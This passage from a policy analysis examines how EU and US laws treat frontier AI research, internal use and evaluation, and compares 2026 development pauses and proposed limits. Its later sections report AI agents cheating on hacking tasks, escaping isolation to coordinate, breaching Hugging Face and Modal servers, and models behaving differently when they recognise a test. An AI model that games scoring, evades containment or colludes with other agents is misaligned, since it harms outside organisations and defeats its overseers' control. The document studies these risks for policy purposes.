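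Article 60 allows tests outside a sandbox for listed kinds of high-risk system, including those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The developer must submit a plan to the authority, obtain approval and register the test. The test can normally last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six if it explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. Under Article 61, the people affected must normally give informed consent, and they may withdraw at any time.

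The requirement that people can reverse the results excludes many tests that would have the effects of deployment. If a system wrongly rejects a job applicant during a trial, a recruiter can reconsider the application. The requirement is much harder to meet for an AI agent that sends emails or changes software on a live server, since other people may act on the results before anyone notices a mistake.

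Article 60 also covers only high-risk systems, which leaves a large gap. A developer that wants to test a general-purpose model as a coding assistant usually cannot use the Article 60 procedure or get its protection. The developer would have to join a sandbox or accept that the test may count as a release.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's original proposal did not change Articles 2(6) and 2(8). It would have extended Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but not to general-purpose models.

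### How a developer could stretch the exclusions

Legal scholars have criticised the exclusion for scientific research as hard to apply. In a commentary cited by Pistillo, Van Eecke and Regenhardt observe that one project might have both scientific and practical applications, which makes it doubtful whether the exclusion applies. The word "sole" should decide such cases against the developer, but only if a regulator can show that the developer planned the practical application.

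Article 2(6) excludes systems "or" models built solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks the word "or" could mean that if a developer builds its commercial model into a special system for laboratory use, the system is outside the Act but the model is not. This might be sensible for a real experiment, but it would also let a developer choose which part of a project to describe as research.

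A company could also divide a project between the laboratory and the field. It might keep a diagnostic model in its laboratory, receive scans from hospitals, and send back the findings as research results. It could argue that the system never left the laboratory and that Article 2(6) also excludes the system's output. This argument should fail if doctors use the findings to treat patients, because research is then no longer the sole purpose.

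The greater difficulty is that a regulator may never learn of the arrangement. The London Protocol's amendment on marine geoengineering would require scientists to apply for a permit to show that their work was legitimate research. An AI developer that relies on Article 2(6) decides for itself that the Act does not apply, and the Act does not require it to register the project or explain that decision.

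### Duties that begin during training

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run, although Article 2(8) appears to exempt developers from the Act until release. The Act imposes its heaviest model duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group once its training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it.

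This can happen early in training. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 4 × 10¹⁹ a second together. The training run would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days. If it lasted three months, the notification would be due more than two months before training ended.

The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers may choose to sign, applies the same approach to safety work. Pistillo quotes the code's commitment to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before the model reaches the market. Signatories also agree to continue development only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

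The best way to reconcile these duties with Article 2(8) is to ask whether the developer intends to market the model. A company that plans a release has to prepare for the duties it will face, and much of the evidence about a model's risks comes from its training. A company that trains a model purely as an experiment can rely on the exclusion. This reading makes sense of the text, but two identical training runs can then have different legal consequences if the developers' plans differ. Those plans can also change after training ends, when it is too late to carry out the earlier assessments.

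### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

A developer might also use a model in its own work without releasing it. For example, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release in 2023. The AI Act is unclear about whether it covers such use, and Pistillo examines the arguments on both sides.

The case that the EU AI Act covers a company's internal use is strongest for AI systems. A developer that gives a coding agent to its staff in Dublin is supplying a system for its "own use in the Union", which fits the Act's definition of putting a system into service. The Act also applies to deployers in the Union, and defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, with no exception for the company that built it. If the system runs in California but staff in Dublin use its output, the Act's clause on output used in the Union may also apply.

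However, this reading may have little effect by itself. Most of the Act's duties for AI systems concern high-risk uses, and a coding agent is not normally high-risk. The duties that matter most for frontier AI are those for general-purpose models, which apply only once a developer has placed the model on the market.

Pistillo's main argument for extending the model duties relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Engineers usually use a model through a system that can read files, run commands and search the company's code, so most serious internal use would qualify.

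"Placing on the market" could also be interpreted broadly enough to include a company's use of its own model in its business. The Commission's guidelines support this interpretation by listing use for internal processes among their examples. But few people would say that a tool is on the market when its maker keeps it for its own use, and this interpretation would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Pistillo finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive.

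Consistency also supports reading the Act to cover general-purpose models used internally. If it covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it could apply to a company's narrow tool for sorting invoices but not to its most capable model. Lawmakers concerned about systemic risk probably did not intend that result.

Opponents of this reading can point to Article 3(63), which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model. A developer whose engineers use an unreleased model to write training software could argue that this use falls within the exclusion. Recital 97 also exempts a company from the model duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

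Neither objection is decisive. The exception in Article 3(63) most naturally covers a prototype that researchers are studying, but a model that hundreds of engineers rely on every day is closer to a finished tool. Work on the next commercial model is arguably essential to providing a product, so the proviso in Recital 97 may not cover it.

The argument for coverage also has a weakness, because the rule about building a model into a system appears only in Recital 97. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a wider research exemption that Recital 109 seems to offer, and a developer could use it against him. He could reply that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means, while Recital 109 would change an article whose words are clear. That reply seems right, but a court might not accept it.

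*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the same analysis by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, favours the view that the Act covers internal deployment but still calls the question open. The Act is probably best read as covering a general-purpose model once staff in the Union use it as a working tool. It is much less certain that the model duties apply when every user is in San Francisco. If lawmakers want to cover internal use, they would do better to write it into the Act than to rely on a recital.

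### California's definition of deployment

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, explicitly addresses internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the European one. Under the law's definitions, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model.

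Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A developer's own use is therefore never deployment, even if thousands of employees depend on the model. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of deployment. The definition also excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

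Separate duties cover much of what the definition leaves out. A large developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule. A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the law lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

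This is clearer than the European approach because it doesn't depend on whether an engineer's coding tool counts as being on the market. But while a developer must publish a report on a new model when deploying it, the summaries about internal use go only to the state. Customers and outside researchers may therefore learn little about a powerful model until its release.

The revenue threshold creates another gap. A company that uses its models only internally may have little revenue, however much it spends on training. If it sold nothing, it would be exempt from the duties on internal use.

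The exception for evaluation makes the rule depend partly on purpose, while the rest of it depends on an observable event. Evaluation need only be the "primary" purpose, which is looser than the "sole" purpose in the EU's Article 2(6), so a developer may also hope to win customers. "Evaluating" could mean that outside experts test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or that a bank tries the model for three months to decide whether to buy it. Software companies have long offered "evaluation licences" of the second kind. The definition does not specify which meaning applies, or limit the number of evaluators, the length of their access or what they may pay.

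### New York's law and the federal bills

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53, including in how it defines "deploy" and in treating internal use separately. A developer will have to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The leading federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "deploy" almost the same way as California but imposes much stronger duties. Under the July text, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to deploy it. The developer must also send the Department of Commerce a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

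The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess how well they control catastrophic risk. The assessors would examine internal use as well as release, have access to unredacted records, and report at least every six months. Neither California nor New York requires this kind of continuing outside assessment.

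The FRONTIER Act would also define a safety incident more broadly than California does. In California, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the bill, any loss of control would count, so a developer would have to report an agent that escaped from an internal test even if it hurt nobody. The developer would also have to specify in the report whether the incident involved internal use.

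Two other provisions apply before deployment. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company and its owners, and the provision does not require anyone to approve the model. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

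Later proposals move further away from regulating only release. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of "superintelligence" and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. Their criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist. These proposals would restrict development as well as release, so a developer could not avoid them by keeping a model in-house. But someone would have to test a model to see whether it had the prohibited abilities, and by then the developer might already have built it.

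The boundary also affects whether federal or state law applies. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a wider discussion draft in June 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that for three years the draft would override state laws on how developers build models, but would leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Internal use could fall on either side of this division. It comes before deployment as California defines it, yet it is plainly use, so a developer could argue that the draft overrides state rules on it, and a state could argue that it doesn't.

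Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws with stronger protections for people. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full revised text had not yet appeared.

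Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects passage to be difficult, partly because President Trump resists measures that could hinder the industry. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster than Congress.

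### One unreleased model under four laws

Suppose a large American company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its engineers, including some in Dublin, use the model every day to write software. Two months later the company gives access to 50 other firms "for evaluation". They include a German manufacturer, a New York bank and a California law firm, and all 50 use the model on live work. Nobody pays, and the company has not announced a release.

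| Law | The company's engineers use the model | Fifty firms use it "for evaluation" |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably covered where staff in the Union use it, but disputed | Probably placed on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Not deployment, but the company must manage and report catastrophic risk | Deployment unless evaluation is the primary purpose |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
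| FRONTIER Act, if passed in its July 2026 form | Not deployment, but independent assessors also examine the risks | Deployment unless evaluation is the primary purpose |

In the EU, not charging for the model would not help the company, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. The company might argue that the German manufacturer is only testing an unfinished product. The Commission's guide to EU product rules partly supports this, because it does not treat a transfer as placing on the market if the purpose is to test a pre-production unit still being manufactured. But the manufacturer is using the model for its own business, and Article 2(8) does not exempt real-world testing. Article 60 would probably not help either, unless the manufacturer was using the model for something high-risk, such as screening applicants, and the company had met all of that article's conditions.

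In California, whether this counts as deployment depends on the company's primary purpose in giving the firms access. Firms can use the model for live work as part of a real evaluation, because some failures appear only on real tasks with real deadlines. A regulator could compare the arrangement with its stated aim, as the International Court of Justice did with Japan's whaling. The company should be able to explain why it needs 50 firms, what it is measuring, what data the firms send back, and which results would make it delay the release. If it collects little more than testimonials, evaluation is unlikely to be the primary purpose.

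If this argument succeeds, the company does not have to publish a report before the firms start work. The duties on internal use might not apply either, since the users are outside the company. The gap is only partial, because the company's framework has to cover all its frontier models and the definition of catastrophic risk includes any use. But nobody outside would receive an account of this particular model, even though 50 firms were already using it.

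The FRONTIER Act would give a company with a genuine security concern less reason to call its customers evaluators. If the company deployed a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security, it could send its report to the government and delay publication. Commercial secrecy alone would not qualify, although the company could remove trade secrets from the published version.

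Lawmakers could settle most such cases by treating access as deployment whenever the recipient relies on the model's output in its own business. Giving a safety institute access to attack the model in an isolated environment would still count as evaluation, while giving access to a bank that used the output in its work would count as deployment. Some genuine trials would also count as deployment, but under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act the main extra burden would be publishing a report that the company would have to write before release anyway. A law that prohibited deployment would forbid those trials under the same definition, so lawmakers would need a separate permit for testing on live work, with limits on its size and duration.

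## Frontier training and internal use under a research-only rule

Suppose a legislature went further than any of these laws and banned companies from releasing new frontier models, but still allowed research. A company could still train a larger model, keep it on its servers and let thousands of employees use it. The ban would stop outside customers from using the model for fraud or for help with a weapon. Whether it would address the main risks depends on how much can go wrong while the model is inside the company.

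### Risks that come before release

In January 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It argues that testing before sale works well for cars and toys because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model can also harm people who never use it, and some of those harms don't depend on the model being released.

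One risk is theft. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, whether or not the developer meant to sell it. METR adds that training is harder to undo than use. If a company withdraws a model from customers or tells its staff to stop using it, the risks from that use end. But as long as the weights exist, someone can steal them, even if the company never runs the model again. Few companies would delete weights that cost so much to make, and deletion would not recover a copy that a thief already had.

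Employees might also misuse a model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended. METR's examples are an AI agent that sabotages research, copies its weights to outside computers or persuades people to help it. METR thought such behaviour could begin during training. This was largely a forecast at the time, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) notes that models have since breached other companies' systems during testing.

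In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research examined the further risk that a company will use its model to build the next one. If the developers do not notice that the model's goals differ from theirs, it could pass those goals on to its successor. Each better model would also speed up work on the next, leaving people less time to find the problem. They also worried that a small group could gain enormous power from such a model before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

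In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These figures are self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

METR has since made an outside estimate, reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the acceleration came from AI itself. This is better evidence than the 26 per cent figure, although METR depended on the access Anthropic gave it.

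A ban on release would indirectly reduce these risks somewhat, because sales help pay for training. But investors might keep funding a company whose unreleased model was speeding up its research, and a government laboratory would not need customers. METR accepts that testing before release prevents many harms, but it also wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, secure their weights before building more powerful models, and disclose how they manage both. A rule that regulated only release would not require any of these measures.

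### The gap between internal and public models

A release ban could make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, published in AI Futures Notes by a group that forecasts AI development, argues that companies should not delay release unless they also slow development and internal use. The danger could begin inside the company, although many people picture an AI takeover happening after a dangerous model reaches the public. If an earlier model built the dangerous one, the earlier model's goals would already have shaped it, and a test just before release would come too late.

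Under a release ban, the public would know less about what AI can do. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. Legislators and independent researchers had to judge the state of AI mainly from older models. The gap between the company's internal models and its public ones would widen with every model it trained.

The post is tentative and concedes that release has drawbacks. Criminals get access too. Competitors can use the model in their own research or train their models on its output, which AI Futures Notes considers plausibly the biggest drawback. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from them. Longer delays before release might therefore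 preserve the American lead. But ChinaTalk does not count such delays as a slowdown, because the leading companies' models would keep improving at the same rate.

A government could narrow the gap in knowledge without general release by requiring companies to publish test results for their internal models or give outside researchers access to them. AI Futures Notes says that access for a few partners misses most of the benefits. This is probably right about public awareness, since people learn more from using a model than from reading about one. It is less convincing about the risks of theft or sabotage, which a small team of experts with good access can assess better than millions of customers can.

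For models nearly able to automate AI research, the post favors releasing the model to the public before the company uses it in its own research, which is roughly the opposite of a research-only restriction.

### What the 2026 pauses stopped

Developers faced the same choice about where to draw the line when they slowed their own work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning for its latest models. As described, the pause covered training to prepare a model for customers but not the same kind of training done to study how agents learn. OpenAI also kept its largest planned frontier run on hold until late that month, and applying that hold did not require judging the run's purpose.

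In September, OpenAI set a different restriction after an internal model circumvented safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. For its most capable models, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and inference with tool use, which it defined broadly. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting the model operate programs such as a web browser.

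Drawing the line between research and deployment at contact with the outside world suits that kind of incident. An agent that can send requests to a server can do damage whether its developers call the work training, testing or research. A model that only produces text for a person to read can do damage only if someone acts on the text. But the line does little to prevent theft of the weights, which stay where they are. It also does not stop a model from helping to build its successor, since an engineer can copy and run the model's code.

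The wording left some doubt about whether the pause covered pretraining, which needs no tools. If "with tool use" applied to all three activities, pretraining could continue. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes OpenAI as having paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, without the tool-use qualification. A law would have to state in its text whether pretraining is covered, whereas a company can decide that internally.

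On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety work and setting up computers that better protect model weights. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

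This is the only one of these pauses that responds directly to METR's point about theft, because a thief cannot take weights that do not yet exist. If the new computers are ready by January, the next model will be safer from its first day. The pause does much less to slow capability growth, since researchers can keep running smaller experiments and working with existing models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the delay.

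Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since a company can lose a good part of its lead over a competitor without much changing when someone builds a dangerous model.

Outsiders also can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and nobody will see pretraining begin. The company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes the delay believable, but Anthropic is the only source for its dates, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

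### Waiting before a model helps to build its successor

Anthropic also announced that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model internally for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions), security and safety is exempt.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed putting a speed limit of this kind into law. According to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, the successor builds another, and nobody intervenes or understands what is happening. Amodei does not think AI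 can do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon.

The wait restricts internal use, which a release ban would not. The wait alone would let a company sell a new model on the first day, but the company would have to keep its own researchers from using that model to improve the next one. A government worried about both misuse and self-improvement would need separate rules for each.

How much time a wait gains depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose research with the new model goes s times as fast as research with the old one, and the company has to wait w days. Its researchers keep using the old model in the meantime, so they complete work that would have taken w/s days with the new one. The wait therefore costs them

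w × (1 − 1/s)

days. If the new model makes research one and a half times as fast, a 14-day wait costs about 5 days and a 75-day wait costs 25. If it makes research three times as fast, the figures are about 9 and 50. The wait slows a company most when AI does most of the research, which is also when slowing down matters most.

Olle Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that Anthropic could no longer control the technology after six more generations of Claude, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He deliberately favours Anthropic by assuming no progress during the waits. By the formula above, if each new generation made research one and a half times as fast, the total would be only 28 days.

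Eli Lifland reaches similar figures with a more detailed model. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they depend on forecasts of abilities that no AI model yet has.

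The critics disagree with Amodei about more than the length of the waiting period. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do, and objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait alone. Lifland would pause AI research and development now and use the time to negotiate an agreement with China, though he also supports a longer waiting period. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example requires it to race, which makes other companies race too. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

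His reply is an argument against stopping, not against waiting longer than 14 days. But a short wait gives testers two weeks to look for dangerous behaviour before the model can alter the software that trains its successor, a benefit these calculations leave out. Lifland also sees some value in practising the technique.

A legal wait would need a precise starting point. Developers improve models in many small steps, and each step produces a new set of weights. If the wait applied only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", as Amodei proposes, a company could avoid it by making ten small improvements, none of them significant on its own. If every step started a new wait, the company might never be allowed to use its latest version. A regulator could avoid both problems by comparing each version with the most capable one that had already completed a wait, and requiring a new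 wait once the total improvement passed a set amount.

### Limits on computation and capability

Proposals for a moratorium on frontier AI usually restrict training itself. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter encouraged research to make existing systems safer and more reliable. It did not specify how to measure "more powerful", so a company could have disputed whether the pause covered its next model.

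*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a limit on training computation. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. The 100,000-chip cluster that would pass the EU's threshold in about three days would reach the proposed limit in about seven hours.

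A limit like this applies before a model exists, so it reduces the risk of theft and internal misuse as well as the risks of release. Inspectors can also estimate computation from the number of chips and how long they run, without asking what the training is for. But the limit weakens as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after four years a run at the limit would achieve what takes 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations today. Scher and his colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scientists could still study existing models and train small ones, but someone would have to decide which research was too dangerous, and they couldn't do that by counting chips.

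Lifland prefers to cap the total computation a company uses for AI research and development. Unlike a limit on single runs, this would also restrict a company that ran thousands of small experiments or large numbers of AI researchers. It would allow any kind of research within the total. The cap would not cover computation for serving customers, so companies would have a reason to describe research as customer service, the opposite of the usual temptation.

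OpenAI proposed limits on capability on the same day as Amodei's essay. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower figure means better prediction. A model that typically gives the correct next fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

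Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, so a threshold based on it could take effect before anyone uses the model. But perplexity depends on the test text and how the software splits it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. It is also a poor guide to what happens after pretraining, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that interpreting such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

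Amodei likewise wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power, but he expects constant disputes over its use, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. A limit on computation may stop some harmless training, but its main advantage is that two inspectors with the same records should reach the same answer.

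| Measure | What it stops | Research it permits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | Other training and research, apart from the largest planned run |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and running the most capable models with tools | Work on less capable models, and perhaps work without tools |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of the next model until at least January | Smaller experiments and research with existing models |
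| Waits of 14 or 60 to 90 days | Using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Research with older models, and safety work with the new one |
| Limit of 10²⁴ operations | Larger training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Smaller runs and study of existing models |
| Cap on research computation | Any research beyond the total | Any research within it |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | More powerful systems without sufficient safeguards | Work below the next threshold |

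### Whether to exempt safety work

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Slowing safety research equally would leave a company no better prepared, which is a good reason to exempt it. But an exemption only helps if someone can distinguish safety work from work that makes models more capable.

Some tasks are easy to classify. Protecting servers against theft is mainly safety work, since it does almost nothing to improve the next model. Testing whether a new model can design a weapon is also mainly safety work, provided the results go to the people deciding about safeguards.

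Other tasks serve both purposes. To test whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack, evaluators build a simulated network and a program that scores each attempt. Engineers can use the same network and scores for reinforcement learning, which will make the agent better at attacks. A model that finds errors in another model's code helps people supervise AI, but it can also supply the scores for training a better programmer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences guide training, began partly as alignment research and later helped make chatbots commercially successful.

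Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt from the 14-day rule, and Tech Trenches identifies this as the rule's weak point. Suppose a team asks the new model on the third day for a more reliable way to train models to tell the truth, and the model suggests a method that also halves the cost of training. The team can call the project alignment research and give the method to its colleagues the same day.

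A regulator could prevent this by restricting how companies use the results. Until the wait ended, capability research could not use code, data or training methods that the new model produced during exempt work. Compliance would be easier to check than the researchers' intentions, because companies keep records of who changed their training software and when. The test from the whaling case would also help. If researchers needed 10,000 simulated tasks to test a safety monitor but had the model create 10 million, they would have to justify the excess.

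Two weeks is too short for an agency to examine every project, so it would have to approve categories of work in advance. Disputes about particular projects could go to the outside evaluators Amodei wants the law to place inside companies, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. A company that can choose or dismiss its evaluators has an advantage in a dispute, so the law would need to protect their appointment and access.

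The software that assigns work to chips records when a pretraining run starts, so these evaluators could confirm that Anthropic had kept to its January date. Records of requests to the new model would also show them which teams used it, how often and for what declared purpose. If safety projects normally accounted for 10 per cent of those requests but 60 per cent during each wait, the company would probably be relabelling other work. But evaluators couldn't tell from these records whether a researcher had read the model's answer during a safety project and then used the idea elsewhere, which may happen without any code being copied.

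Governments currently have little of this information. According to Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research has called for reports to government on how far companies have automated AI development. Regular reports would give regulators a baseline, so they could see whether AI's part in capability research fell during a wait.

The exemption could also vary with the length of the wait. For a 14-day wait, it could cover only testing, monitoring and securing the new model, since other safety research would lose at most two weeks. A 90-day wait would hold back safety research much more, particularly if the new model was far better at it than the old one. Safety researchers would have a stronger case for using the new model to work on new training methods, but outside evaluators should approve those projects and control when the results reach the rest of the company.

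## Red-teaming and evaluations that reach real systems

Even the narrowest exemption for safety work would let a company test a new model immediately, and testing has its own risks. During several evaluations in 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. A research-only restriction would normally permit such evaluations, because they were meant to find out what the models could do.

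### Realism and containment

Evaluators learn more about an AI agent when they test it in a setting that resembles real use. Written questions can test what a model knows about hacking, but not whether it can carry out an attack. To test that, evaluators often use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag".

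A criminal with the same model would have internet access, so evaluators who test the model without it may underestimate the danger. Evaluators also often switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, to measure what the model itself can do.

Each of these choices removes a protection for outsiders. A sealed network confines any damage to the network itself, but an agent with internet access and no filters can affect people outside the test.

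How much realism evaluators need depends on what they are testing. An accurate copy of a server is usually enough to test whether a model can break into that kind of server. To test whether the model would break in without permission, evaluators also need to know how it interprets its situation.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

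Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test.

Agents that can explore their surroundings have more information about where they are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put an open-source agent in a sandbox in 2026 and tried to hide where it was. AISI reported in April that the agent had nevertheless identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

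A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse, because it may conclude that nobody can get hurt. This is particularly dangerous if the model is wrong, as two of Anthropic's models were in 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks, to learn what the models could do and what safeguards they would need. Most of what followed came from an unreleased research model. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and began exchanging messages on a shared board.

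Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents were involved and that they had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the results.

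Some of them looked for help on outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and access to the company's messaging platform. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud service, and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

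Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It made the attack public on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

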